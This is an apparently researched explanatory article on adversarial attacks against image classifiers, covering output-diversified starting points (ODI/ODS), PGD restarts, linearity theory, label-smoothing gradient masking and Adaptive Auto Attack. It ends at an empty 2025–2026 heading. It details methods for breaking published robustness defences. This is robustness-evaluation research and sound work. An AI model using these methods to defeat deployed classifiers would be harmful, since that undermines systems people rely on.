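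Franceschi and colleagues fitted the remaining constant on a linear classifier of handwritten digits and got about 0.72. The same constant gave accurate predictions for VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet images. Rounding an image's colours to three bits, or eight levels per channel, visibly distorts the whole picture, but they found that it usually left VGG-19's label unchanged. The rounding errors act much like random noise and mostly cancel out.

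Other results for linear models agree. In an example from *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), the worst-case distance stays at 0.1 as the number of dimensions, D, grows, but the robustness to random noise keeps rising and is at least 15 times the worst-case distance at D = 2,500. Similarly, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes how a linear regression model in high dimensions can resist most perturbations with almost no loss in ordinary performance, although resisting every perturbation still requires some loss.

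The factor of √D in this theory is much larger than the 11 and 17 that Tashiro and colleagues measured, because the theory compares noise with the best direction for an attack, while ODS follows a random combination of logits. The advantage of ODS is √(D/k), which shrinks as the classifier responds to more directions. The theory also concerns the distance to a boundary, and the logits can vary a lot without the image crossing one.

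### Does the gap grow with image size?

If k stays the same, √(D/k) doubles whenever the height and width of the image double. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues explain how this could happen in a real network. Developers usually give a new network random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, so the derivative for each pixel value shrinks as 1/√D. Random noise of a fixed strength per pixel then has about the same effect on the output at any image size, because the pixels' contributions partly cancel and adding them up contributes only a factor of √D, which offsets the smaller derivatives. When a change follows the gradient, all D contributions add up without cancelling, so its effect grows as √D.

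They proved this √D growth for a wide range of networks before training. In experiments it persisted after ordinary and adversarial training, but stronger regularisation during training (a penalty that keeps the gradients small) reduced and eventually removed it.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (June 2026) tested the effect of image size in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank the same pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on each side, which changed D but kept the content the same. They used three collections: vegetable seeds, dishes of food, and AI-generated images that the classifier had to match to the generator that made them. For each collection and size, they trained four types of network, once with no defence and once with each of three defences, for a total of 192 networks. They measured the distortion (the mean squared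 change per pixel value) that PGD needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

As the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels, the required distortion for the most robust network at each size fell about 6-fold on food, 15-fold on seeds and over 20-fold on generated images. The number of pixel values rose 39-fold, and under the scaling that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived for untrained networks, the distortion should fall by the same factor. The smaller drops fit their finding that training against attacks can weaken the effect of dimension. But the relationship isn't simple, because the drop for a ResNet-50 with no defence was about 8-fold on food and 130-fold on generated images.

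Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that an attack aimed at a particular wrong class needed, on average, only 2.2 to 3.9 times the squared distortion of an attack that accepted any wrong class. Changes that follow a gradient can therefore push the outputs toward many different classes, which is what ODS relies on. But the researchers did not measure random noise or the spread of logits, so their results don't directly test whether the gap between noise and ODS grows with image size.

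The experiment also casts doubt on a different explanation based on dimension. Some theorems imply that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions if each class of images is spread widely over the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated that real classes occupy an extremely small volume, and that this makes one well-known bound of this kind meaningless for their images. The cancellation argument doesn't have this problem, because it depends on the classifier's gradients and requires no assumption about how the images are distributed.

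They left open whether the drop in distortion comes from geometry, the data or the networks. One of their results suggests that the size of the network's own input isn't the whole explanation. Their classifiers based on CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and text, resize every picture to 224×224, so the network always has the same number of inputs. The required distortion still fell about 6.5-fold on food for the undefended version.

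## Can outputs be more diverse than inputs, and does non-linearity make them so?

Pixels and logits have different units, so whether outputs seem more diverse than inputs depends on the scale used for each. *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020), an earlier version of their paper, reports both distances for CIFAR-10 starting points. Random starts were 1.42 apart in pixels and 0.38 apart in logits, while ODI starts were 2.18 and 6.41 apart. With pixel values from 0 to 1, as in these figures, the outputs seem less diverse than the inputs for random starts and more diverse for ODI. On the equally common scale from 0 to 255, the pixel distances become 362 and 555, and the outputs seem far less diverse for both methods.

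Comparing the two methods with each other avoids this problem. For the same pixel distance, ODI produced about 11 times as much logit distance as random starts did.

### Two meanings of "exceed"

The Lipschitz constant K of a classifier f is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. Averaging over all pairs in a set of starting points gives the same limit for the mean pairwise distances, so output diversity is at most K times input diversity. By this measure, output diversity can exceed input diversity only if K is above 1. The ODI starts had a ratio of 6.41/2.18, or 2.9, so that network's K must be at least 2.9.

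A linear function can have a K above 1. For example, 10x has K = 10 because it makes every distance ten times as large. The toy cat classifier is also linear, and its K is 11.7. The two opposite corners of its ball lie along the direction it stretches most, which is why their logits were so far apart. The classifier shrinks distances at right angles to that direction to 0.97 times their original size.

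If diversity means the number of different values instead, outputs can never exceed inputs. A deterministic classifier gives the same logits whenever it receives the same image, so ten starting points produce at most ten different sets of logits. Entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable a random choice is, obeys the same limit. A random choice among eight different images has an entropy of 3 bits, and the entropy of the resulting logits is 3 bits if all eight sets differ and less if any coincide. This holds for any deterministic function, however non-linear. (The entropy formula for continuous quantities can rise, but this again reflects the units. Multiplying a number by ten adds 3.3 bits.)

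A few functions of one variable show that non-linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for outputs to be further apart than inputs:

| Function | Linear? | Two inputs | Input distance | Output distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | yes | 0 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.1x | yes | 0 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| tanh(x) | no | 5 and 6 | 1 | 0.00008 |
| sin(100x) | no | 0 and π/200 | 0.016 | 1 |
| sin(100x) | no | 0 and π/50 | 0.063 | 0 |

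The tanh function levels off at 1, so it maps all large inputs to nearly the same output. The rapidly oscillating sine can multiply the distance between two inputs by 64 or reduce it to zero, depending on the inputs. Its outputs are never more than 2 apart, so it must bring very distant inputs closer together.

### What non-linearity adds

In a non-linear classifier, unlike a linear one, the effect of a given change to the pixels depends on their starting values. Suppose the toy classifier's fox logit has an extra term, 50 · max(0, a − 0.05), where a is the change to the first pixel's brightness. The term is zero until a exceeds 0.05. Increasing a from 0 to 0.05 lowers the fox logit by 0.4, but increasing it from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the logit by 2.1.

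The bend also gives the attack a new direction. At the original picture, the fox row of the Jacobian is (−8, −8), so an attack raises the fox logit by darkening both pixels. Past the bend, the row is (42, −8), so the attack should brighten the first pixel and darken the second. In a linear classifier, every ODS step is a weighted sum of the same few Jacobian rows, and a second step with the same weights repeats the first. In a non-linear classifier, the second step can change the pixels in a way that no weights could have produced at the original picture.

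This can help or hurt an attack. The PGD run that previously got stuck with both pixels at +0.10 now finds an error there, because the fox logit (1.8) is higher than the cat logit (1.7). But a similar bend for negative values of a, subtracting 50 · max(0, −a − 0.05), would remove the original fox error when both pixels are at −0.10.

Tashiro and colleagues measured how much the direction of the loss gradient varied between starts on their CIFAR-10 network. They used the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for a right angle. The average was 0.90 for random starts and 0.67 for ODI starts. In a linear classifier, the cosine would be exactly 1 for two starts with the same CTC. For two starts with different CTCs, it would be 0.5 if the Jacobian's rows were equally long and at right angles to each other. Such a classifier could produce the average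 of 0.67 if about two thirds of the pairs had different CTCs, so the average alone doesn't show how non-linear the network was.

### Curves through random deep networks

Theoretical work on deep networks with random weights seems to offer much stronger support for the idea that non-linearity creates diversity. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied what happens to distances as inputs pass through many wide layers. On average, each layer multiplies the squared length of a small random change by a stretch factor:

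χ₁ = σ_w² · average of φ′(√q* · z)² over standard normal z

Here σ_w² sets the variance of the weights, φ is the non-linear function that each unit applies, and q* is the mean squared input to a unit. If χ₁ is below 1, nearby points converge as they pass through the layers, and Poole and colleagues call the network ordered. If χ₁ is above 1, nearby points separate, and they call it chaotic. With χ₁ = 1.5, for example, a tiny change would grow to about 58 times its original length after 20 layers.

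To see the effect on larger shapes, they sent a circle of inputs through networks with 1,000 units per layer. In the chaotic phase, the length of the output curve grew exponentially with depth. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2016) gave a similar result for two piecewise linear activation functions, ReLU and hard tanh. It used the usual definition of the length of a curve x(t), ∫ ‖dx/dt‖ dt, and derived a lower bound on its growth. In the paper's experiments, curves also grew in convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, although pooling layers, which merge neighbouring values, shortened them.

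A curve can be long even when its end points are close together. As x goes from 0 to 2π, sin(100x) travels a total distance of 400 but stays between −1 and 1 and finishes where it began. Curves are confined in a similar way in the networks that Poole and colleagues studied. The size of each point's signal settles at the level q*, often within four layers, so all the points end up about the same distance from the origin. The curve can then get longer only by folding and tangling on a sphere of fixed size.

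The distance between any two separate points also settles, usually after about 20 layers. If their signals become uncorrelated, as happens with large weights, the distance approaches √(2q*) per unit, whatever it was at the start. With q* = 1, a pair of points 0.01 apart and a pair 1.7 apart both end up about 1.4 apart. The network increases small distances and reduces large ones, as the oscillating sine does.

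A long output curve implies a large Lipschitz constant. *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2019) makes the connection by replacing the curve with a series of points, so that its length reflects how far the network stretches neighbouring pairs. If the output curve is 64 times as long as the input curve, as in the sine example, the constant must be at least about 64. Some close pairs of inputs therefore have outputs that are far apart, but an attack's starting points may not include any of these pairs.

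Poole and colleagues also separated the effect of non-linearity from that of stretching. Enlarging a circle makes it longer but flatter, so it still turns through one full circle in total. In a chaotic network, each layer's non-linearity adds new bends while the layer stretches the curve, so the total turning grows exponentially with depth. Non-linearity therefore produces a variety of directions that no linear network could, however much it stretched its inputs.

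### The correction for ReLU networks

*Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length* (Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick, 2021) showed that the length of a curve doesn't grow with depth in ReLU networks with the usual initial weights, whose variance is 2 divided by the number of inputs to the layer. Hanin and colleagues found that the theorem by Raghu and colleagues was missing a factor of 2 in a denominator, and Raghu's group confirmed the mistake. For wide layers with the usual weights, the published bound implied growth by a factor of about 1.41 per layer. The corrected factor is about 0.71, so the bound no longer implies growth.

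Weights that are larger than usual still make the outputs grow exponentially with depth. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the weights of every layer by C multiplies the outputs by C to the power of the depth. But this only rescales the logits, so it creates no new errors for an attack to find.

Hanin and colleagues also proved that, for fully connected ReLU networks, the expected length of the output curve is at most √(outputs/inputs) times the length of the input curve. The expected length falls slightly with depth, for example by about 12% with 20 hidden layers of 100 units. They explain that a deep network could stretch a curve exponentially if each layer's most sensitive direction lined up with the next layer's, but in random networks these directions are unrelated.

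The upper bound is more informative about output diversity than the earlier lower bound. The network maps a straight line between two starting points to a curve at least as long as the distance between their logits, so the limit on length also applies to average logit distance. Before training, logit distance is on average at most 5.7% of pixel distance with 3,072 pixel values and ten classes, and at most 8.2% with the dimensions of ImageNet. Preliminary experiments by Hanin and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks behave similarly. One with 768 inputs and five outputs shortened curves to about 8% of their length, as the formula predicts.

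None of this has been proved for trained classifiers. Training can change both the scale of the logits and the alignment between layers. On Tashiro and colleagues' trained network, the random starts had a ratio of 26%. Random and trained networks also differ in the shape of their decision boundaries. Poole and colleagues found that a random network's boundary becomes exponentially curved in some directions as the network gets deeper, whereas Fawzi and colleagues found that trained networks have nearly flat boundaries around ordinary images.

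### Local linearity after adversarial training

Adversarial training tends to make networks more linear around the data, as Roth and colleagues found. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured its effect on the loss, using the largest error of a linear approximation anywhere in the ball:

γ = max over δ of | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x) |

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. They trained CIFAR-10 networks against PGD attacks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, with ε = 8/255. For the networks trained against one or two steps, γ was around 10, and a strong attack reduced their accuracy to 0.0%. For those trained against four or more steps, γ was around 0.1, and accuracy under the same attack was about 46%.

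Networks trained against weak attacks had learned to defeat those attacks without becoming robust. Their loss surfaces were so jagged that the gradient gave little information about where nearby errors were. This is a form of gradient masking, in which errors still exist but the model's gradients mislead the attack. The networks that resisted strong attacks had much smoother loss surfaces.

γ describes the loss, however, and the diversity argument concerns the logits. Suppose a linear two-class classifier has a true-class logit 5 above the other at the original image, and 5 below it somewhere in the ball. The cross-entropy loss rises from 0.007 to 5.007, but its gradient at the original image predicts a rise to only 0.07. γ is therefore at least 4.9 even though the logits are exactly linear. A large γ may thus come from the loss function instead of the network, and multiplying all the logits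 by a constant also changes it.

Qin and colleagues then added γ to the training objective as a penalty, along with a penalty on the gradient's effect on the loss. This let them train a robust network with only a few attack steps. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses a penalty on the same kind of error to prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on an attack that takes little compute loses its robustness to stronger attacks. In both cases, designers tried to remove strong non-linearity inside the ball, so a hypothesis that depends on it may apply least to the best defences.

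### Does ODI gain more on non-linear models?

Tashiro and colleagues proposed that a more non-linear model can have a larger gap between input and output diversity, so ODI should help more. They suggested this after comparing PGD from ODI starts with PGD from random starts on several datasets and finding that ODI helped least on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They called the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models "arguably" more non-linear than the MNIST model but didn't measure non-linearity in any of them.

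The comparison also varied much else:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, ResNet50 | ImageNet, ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra fall in accuracy with ODI (points) | 0.25 | 1.71 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| ε, on a 0 to 1 scale | 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.0005 | 0.016 |
| Pixel values | 784 | 3,072 | about 150,000 | about 150,000 |
| Classes | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Adversarial training | yes | yes | no | yes |
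| Test images | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The way ODI's gains varied with the size of the ball counts against their explanation. Only non-linearity inside the ball can affect an attack, and a given network departs further from its linear approximation in a larger ball. Yet ODI gained least in the largest ball and most in the smallest, where each pixel value could change by only about an eighth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. The ResNet50 attacked there had no adversarial training, so it may have been unusually non-linear for a ball of that size, but even a network without such training may be close to linear over so small a distance.

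The small gain on MNIST may also be due to image size. For linear classifiers, the formula √(6D/(πk)) gives the minimum ratio between the logit distances of ODI and random starts. This minimum is 12 for MNIST, 24 for CIFAR-10 and 17 for ImageNet, so the gap between input and output diversity could be smallest on MNIST even if every model were linear.

The MNIST model had about as many errors left to find as the CIFAR-10 model, even though its accuracy under the random-start attack was about 90%, twice as high. With tuned settings and longer runs, Tashiro and colleagues lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on MNIST and 2.0 points on CIFAR-10, compared with the random starts. Standard ODI had achieved 84% of that drop on CIFAR-10 but only 11% on MNIST, where the errors were much harder to reach.

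The tuned attack used about a million gradient steps per image on MNIST and about 3,000 on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the MNIST model was far from linear. If a ten-class model were exactly linear in the ball, its margin loss could have at most nine separate peaks, one for each wrong class, and an attack could reach all of them with nine targeted runs. Needing hundreds of restarts to make the model misclassify an image is more typical of a rough loss surface than of a nearly linear one.

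Tashiro and colleagues' choice of step size fits this too. For the tuned attack on MNIST, they replaced two ODI steps of 0.3 with 50 steps of 0.05, because they considered steps of 0.3 unsuitable for such a large ball. In a linear model, both settings would reach the same corner. Smaller steps help only if the gradient changes between steps. The gain on MNIST may therefore have been small because the model was too non-linear for two large steps to work well, which is nearly the opposite of the original explanation.

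They suspected a different cause, gradient masking, when ODI failed to improve another attack on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack. Masking would interfere with ODI because ODI relies on gradients. Qin and colleagues describe strong non-linearity as one cause of masking, but gradients that shrink to zero can also cause it.

ODI also doesn't need non-linearity to be useful. In the original toy classifier, which is linear, about 48% of ODI's random weights lead to the corner with the fox error, while PGD finds the error from 36% of uniformly random starts. Five restarts would miss it about 4% of the time with ODI and 11% with uniformly random starts. In high dimensions the advantage could be much larger, because random starts would nearly always share the same CTC.

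Some evidence supports a weaker version of the hypothesis, that a better search helps more when the loss surface is less linear. Qin and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 models against increasingly strong attacks, adding steps and restarts and finally targeting every wrong class. As the attack grew stronger, accuracy fell by 5.64 points for a model with ordinary adversarial training, but by only 2.18 for one trained with the linearity penalty. They argued that a weak attack is often enough when the loss is nearly linear, because a single step finds the best perturbation when the loss is exactly linear.

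But none of these attacks used ODI, and the models differed in more than linearity, because the penalty also acted on the size of the gradients. A third kind of model, trained with a method called TRADES, lost even less when the attack changed from untargeted to one aimed at every class. On the larger of two architectures, the TRADES model lost 1.1 points, compared with 2.1 for the model with the linearity penalty and 5.5 for the one with ordinary adversarial training. TRADES has no explicit penalty on non-linearity, and Qin and colleagues didn't report its γ, so it is unclear whether linearity explains the ranking.

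Tashiro and colleagues' tests on six other CIFAR-10 defences would have been a better place to look for the effect. All six tests used the same images and the same ball, with ε = 8/255, yet the gain from ODI ranged from 0.84 to 16.97 points, so it clearly depends heavily on the model. The cause could be non-linearity, but no one measured it for these six models.

No one seems to have published a direct test of this hypothesis. One could train a single architecture with several strengths of Qin and colleagues' penalty, keeping the data and ε fixed. For each model, one would measure the error of the linear approximation for the logits as a share of their total change, so that rescaling the logits has no effect. If the hypothesis is right, the less linear models should have a larger ratio of ODI logit distances to random-start logit distances, and ODI should lower their accuracy by more than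 random starts do with the same amount of computation. The prediction about ratios has little support so far, since the ratios measured on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were no larger than those of a linear classifier.

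## Do output-diverse starting points make white-box attacks stronger?

ODI makes the logits at an attack's starting points much more varied, but this helps only if some of the new starts lead to errors that random starts miss. Suppose a single run of an attack has a 0.1 chance of finding an error for some image. Twenty independent runs would have a 0.88 chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding one. If all twenty runs repeat the same search, they succeed or fail together, and the chance stays at 0.1. The chance for real restarts is probably between these two. For example, it would be 0.34 if the twenty runs amounted to four independent searches.

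Independence between runs can matter more than the quality of any single start. If a more varied set of starts halved each run's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.05, the chance that at least one of twenty independent runs succeeds would still be 0.64.

However, restarts make little difference for many images. If almost every run finds an error, one run is enough, and if each run has a one in ten thousand chance of finding one, twenty independent runs will nearly always fail too. The effect of restarts on robust accuracy depends on how many images lie between these extremes.

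### How ODI chooses a starting point

For each restart, Tashiro and colleagues choose the starting point as follows:

1. Draw a random point x₀ from the ball around the original image.
2. Draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class. Together these form the vector w.
3. Compute the gradient of wᵀf(x), the weighted sum of the logits, with respect to the pixels.
4. Move every pixel value by η in the direction of the gradient's sign, and project the result back into the ball:

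xₖ₊₁ = Proj( xₖ + η · sign(∇(wᵀf(xₖ))) )

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 once with the same weights.
6. Start the attack from the resulting point.

The usual step size η is ε, so two steps can move a pixel value across the full width of the ball. For ℓ2 attacks, ODI uses the ODS direction itself instead of its signs. Each ODI step takes about as much compute as a PGD step, since both need one gradient.

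In the toy cat classifier, suppose the random weights are −0.5 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.6 for fox. The gradient of the weighted sum is then (−3.4, −4.1), so ODI darkens both pixels and reaches the corner with the fox error before PGD takes a step. With the weights 0.3, 0.5 and −0.4, the gradient is (3.6, 3.4), so ODI brightens both pixels and ends up in the dead end. Each restart draws new weights, so it could go the other way.

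ODI doesn't use the true label. On average, it gives the true class a positive weight in half of all restarts, and it may then begin by making the classifier more confident in the correct answer. PGD with the margin loss is designed to reduce that confidence.

### Results with equal computation

Tashiro and colleagues compared PGD from uniformly random starts with a version that used its first two steps for ODI, giving both the same total number of gradient steps. Both used 20 restarts and the margin loss. Each run had 40 steps on MNIST, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet. All three target models had been adversarially trained.

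They also added ODI to Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. They ran it ten times per image and kept the smallest successful change. The two ODI steps were extra here, but negligible next to the attack's own hundreds of steps.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, PGD from random starts | 90.31% | 46.06% | 43.5% |
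| Robust accuracy, PGD from ODI starts | 90.21% | 44.45% | 42.3% |
| Average smallest ℓ2 change, random starts | 2.27 | 0.71 | 1.58 |
| Average smallest ℓ2 change, ODI starts | 2.25 | 0.67 | 1.32 |

On CIFAR-10, ODI broke about 160 more of the 10,000 test images, a gain of about 1.6 points, while repeated trials varied by only about 0.02 points. The MNIST gain was only 0.10 points, or about ten images, and trials varied by up to 0.05 points. On ImageNet, ODI broke 12 more of 1,000 images and reduced the average ℓ2 change by 16%. The PGD gains in the earlier version of the paper differ from these by 0.1 to 0.2 points, so differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence.

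The first ODI restart was sometimes worse than the first random one. Tashiro and colleagues explained that a random direction isn't always useful and may lead to a poor local optimum, but over many restarts at least one direction is likely to help. Independent restarts can be stronger as a set even when each is weaker on its own. ODI therefore has no clear advantage for someone who can run the attack only once.

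### How much computation does ODI save?

Tashiro and colleagues also compared ODI with two computationally intensive attacks from earlier work, a well-tuned PGD attack and MultiTargeted, which targets a different wrong class on each restart. They tuned their own attack too, using ten ODI steps followed by 140 PGD steps whose size fell a hundredfold during the run. The table shows the results on the CIFAR-10 model.

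| Attack | Steps × restarts | Total steps per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ODI with PGD | 20 × 20 | 400 | 44.45% |
| Tuned PGD | 1,000 × 180 | 180,000 | 44.51% |
| MultiTargeted | 1,000 × 180 | 180,000 | 44.03% |
| Tuned ODI with PGD | 150 × 20 | 3,000 | 44.00% |

The paper reports a 50-fold reduction in computation on CIFAR-10, but the totals in its table give a 60-fold reduction. Standard ODI used 450 times fewer steps than tuned PGD and was a slightly stronger attack. The reduction on MNIST was much smaller. Tuned ODI needed a million steps per image to reach 88.13%, while tuned PGD reached 88.21% with 1.8 million.

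These ratios probably exaggerate the benefit of the starting points. The figure for tuned PGD was measured after 180,000 steps, and the attack may have come close to that result much earlier. The tuned ODI attack also had its own step-size schedule, and Tashiro and colleagues didn't report how well that schedule worked from random starts. The experiment with equal computation is better evidence for ODI because it changed only how each run began.

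The final figure of 44.00% is still strong. AutoAttack, released in the same month as the first version of the ODI paper, left Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model with 44.04% accuracy.

### Why did one defence lose 17 points?

Tashiro and colleagues then attacked six published CIFAR-10 defences. Going from one PGD run to twenty random restarts lowered robust accuracy by only 0.40 to 0.80 points for five of them. Using ODI for the twenty restarts instead lowered it by a further 0.84 to 4.50 points. The random restarts had therefore missed errors that could be found in the same number of steps.

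The sixth defence, Feature Scattering, was the outlier. Its accuracy was 59.69% after one run, 56.49% after twenty random restarts and 39.52% with ODI. The further drop of 16.97 points with ODI moved it from third place among the six defences to last.

*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (2019) introduced this defence. It perturbs a batch of training images together so that their internal features, as a group, move away from those of the clean images. It then trains the classifier on the perturbed images with label smoothing, which gives part of the target probability to the wrong classes.

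In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) identified label smoothing as a likely reason PGD did so badly on Feature Scattering and similar defences. An attack can increase the margin loss either by raising the highest wrong-class logit or by lowering the true-class logit. Label smoothing pushes the wrong-class logits towards equal values, which tends to shrink their gradients. The true-class logit then dominates the combined gradient, so PGD mostly follows the direction that lowers it, even if this leads away from the nearest error.

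Their illustration has one input value, which starts at 0 and may move by up to 2 in either direction. Moving right lowers the true-class logit quickly and the wrong-class logit slowly, so the margin loss rises and PGD moves right. But it reaches the edge of the allowed range before the wrong class overtakes the true one. Moving left would have raised the wrong-class logit enough to cause an error.

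Ma and colleagues tested the explanation by training the same architecture with and without label smoothing. With ordinary adversarial training, smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%. Under an attack they had designed for imbalanced gradients, accuracy was 44.70% without smoothing and 44.54% with it, so the gain under PGD did not mean the model was harder to fool.

This attack, Margin Decomposition, either raises only the highest wrong-class logit or lowers only the true-class logit for its first 20 steps, alternating between restarts. It then uses the full margin loss for 80 steps. The first stage serves the same purpose as ODI but uses two chosen directions instead of random ones. Margin Decomposition left 42.16% accuracy on the Feature Scattering defence, compared with 44.89% for ODI and 69.35% for PGD. It was stronger than ODI on all 17 defences in the study, but it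 also used larger steps that shrank over the run, so the choice of directions may not explain the whole improvement.

Ma and colleagues studied a related defence that also used label smoothing. They found that the margin loss was flat in the direction that lowered the true-class logit but rose steeply in the opposite direction. An attack could therefore succeed by first making the classifier more confident in the correct class. ODI does this in many of its restarts because its weights are random.

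Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, found evidence that this happens on Feature Scattering itself. They recorded the random weights of the ODI restarts that found errors. The average weight was positive for the wrong class the classifier ended up choosing, but also for the true class. They suspected gradient masking.

Most of the 17 points therefore seem to come from PGD being unusually weak against this model. Random directions helped because they included some that a margin-loss attack would normally avoid. The gains on the other five defences are a better guide to what ODI does for a typical model.

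### Re-tests by other researchers

Liu and colleagues compared ODI with PGD on 47 defended models, 35 for CIFAR-10 and 12 for CIFAR-100. They used the margin loss and the same schedule of step sizes for both attacks, with four restarts and about 100 steps per image. Every model had lower robust accuracy under ODI than under PGD.

For the CIFAR-10 models, the median difference between PGD and ODI was 0.79 points. The difference exceeded ten points for only four models, including Feature Scattering at 11.72. It was largest for a defence based on manifold regularization, where accuracy was 52.77% under PGD and 19.73% under ODI. AutoAttack reduced accuracy on that model to 1.35%, so ODI found about two thirds of the errors that PGD missed.

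Ma and colleagues gave PGD and ODI five restarts each on their 17 defences. ODI was stronger on 14 and weaker on three, by 0.02, 0.37 and 1.91 points. But the attacks also differed in their loss, as their PGD used cross-entropy and their ODI used the margin loss. A PGD-style attack with the margin loss was weaker than ODI on all three of those defences, so the choice of loss may explain why ODI was weaker than PGD there.

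The effect of the loss is clearer in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), which includes tests of one defence with many attacks:

| Attack | Steps | Restarts | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 100 | 20 | 50.88% |
| ODS starts | 100 | 100 | 50.94% |
| GAMA-PGD | 100 | 1 | 51.40% |
| PGD | 50 | 1,000 | 55.37% |
| PGD | 1,000 | 1 | 56.15% |

A hundred runs from ODS starts nearly matched AutoAttack, while a thousand random restarts of PGD left accuracy more than four points higher. Most of PGD's shortfall can't be due to a lack of varied starts, because a single run of GAMA-PGD came within half a point of the hundred ODS runs with 1% of their steps. (The AutoAttack row also includes 5,000 queries of Square Attack.)

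GAMA-PGD comes from *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020), which addresses the same problem as in the toy example, where the first gradient led away from the only reachable error. Instead of adding restarts, which multiply the cost, GAMA changes the loss:

L = (highest wrong-class probability) − (true-class probability) + λ · ‖p(x̃) − p(x)‖²

Here p(x) and p(x̃) are the probability vectors for the original and the perturbed image. The last term rewards any large change in the outputs, whichever class it favours. Its weight λ falls to zero during the run, so by the end the attack uses only the ordinary margin. GAMA therefore also pushes the outputs away from their original values early in the search, but within a single run.

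Four more random restarts lowered accuracy under GAMA-PGD by only 0.12 to 0.35 points across ten CIFAR-10 defences. With a better search direction, random restarts added little on these models. The paper's main comparison doesn't include ODI, so it doesn't show whether output-diverse restarts would have lowered accuracy more.

### Adaptive Auto Attack

ODI draws its weights without knowledge of the model. Liu and colleagues suspected that this was wasteful, so they ran ODI with 50 restarts on 11 defences and averaged the weights from the successful restarts. If all directions were equally useful, every average would be close to zero.

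How the averages differed from zero depended on the model. For most defences, the average was negative for the true class and positive for the wrong class the model eventually predicted, as an attacker would expect. For Feature Scattering, both averages were positive. For the manifold regularization defence, the usual signs were reversed, so successful starts tended to come from raising the output for the true class and lowering it for the eventual wrong class.

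Their attack, Adaptive Auto Attack, learns this bias as it runs:

1. On the first restart, use ordinary ODI and record the weights for every image on which the attack finds an error.
2. Add up the recorded weights for each class and keep only the sign of each total.
3. On later restarts, draw the true-class weight from −0.5 to 0.1 if its total was negative, or from −0.1 to 0.5 if it was positive.
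4. Choose one other class at random and give it a weight of 0.8 or −0.8, with the sign of its total.
5. Draw the remaining weights from −1 to 1, as in ODI.

The starts still vary because most of the weights are random, but they are biased toward directions that have already worked on the same model. Liu and colleagues compared them with ODI and with a version that reversed the learned directions. Each attack had five restarts of 30 steps. The table shows the robust accuracy for five of the 11 defences they tested.

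| Defence | Learned directions | Random directions (ODI) | Reversed directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 57.26% | 57.36% | 57.47% |
| MART | 56.48% | 56.58% | 56.86% |
| Feature Scattering | 38.29% | 38.68% | 40.90% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 40.01% | 42.52% | 55.47% |
| Manifold regularization | 7.75% | 9.99% | 24.82% |

On all 11 defences, learned directions gave the best result and reversed directions gave the worst. The gap between them was 0.18 to 0.52 points on seven defences, so the choice of direction made little difference there. On the other four, the gap was 2.6 to 17.1 points.

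The reversed directions should be about as diverse as the learned ones. In a linear classifier, reversing the weights moves the logits just as far in the opposite direction, which leaves the distances between starting points nearly unchanged. Liu and colleagues didn't measure these distances, but the result suggests that an attack's strength depends on the direction in which its starting points move the logits, as well as on how far apart their outputs are.

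Adaptive Auto Attack's second component saves computation. At each restart it ranks the images by their margin loss, drops a share of those furthest from an error, and spends more steps on the rest. The share dropped rises from zero to 97%. Dropping images can only make the attack miss errors, so the final accuracy is still a valid upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

With both components, the attack lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did on all 47 models, by an average of 0.1 points. It needed about a tenth as many forward passes (evaluations of the model) and less than a fifth as many backward passes (gradient computations). It also won a 2021 competition for white-box attacks on defended models, ahead of 1,680 other teams.

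The learned directions account for only part of this. In a test on four defences with 500 steps per image, the larger gain came from replacing random starts with ODI, which lowered accuracy by 0.37 to 0.91 points on three of the defences and by 14.42 on Feature Scattering. Adding the learned directions to ODI lowered accuracy by another 0.04 to 0.64 points, and then dropping the hard images lowered it by a further 0.08 to 1.17.

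### Use in 2025 and 2026

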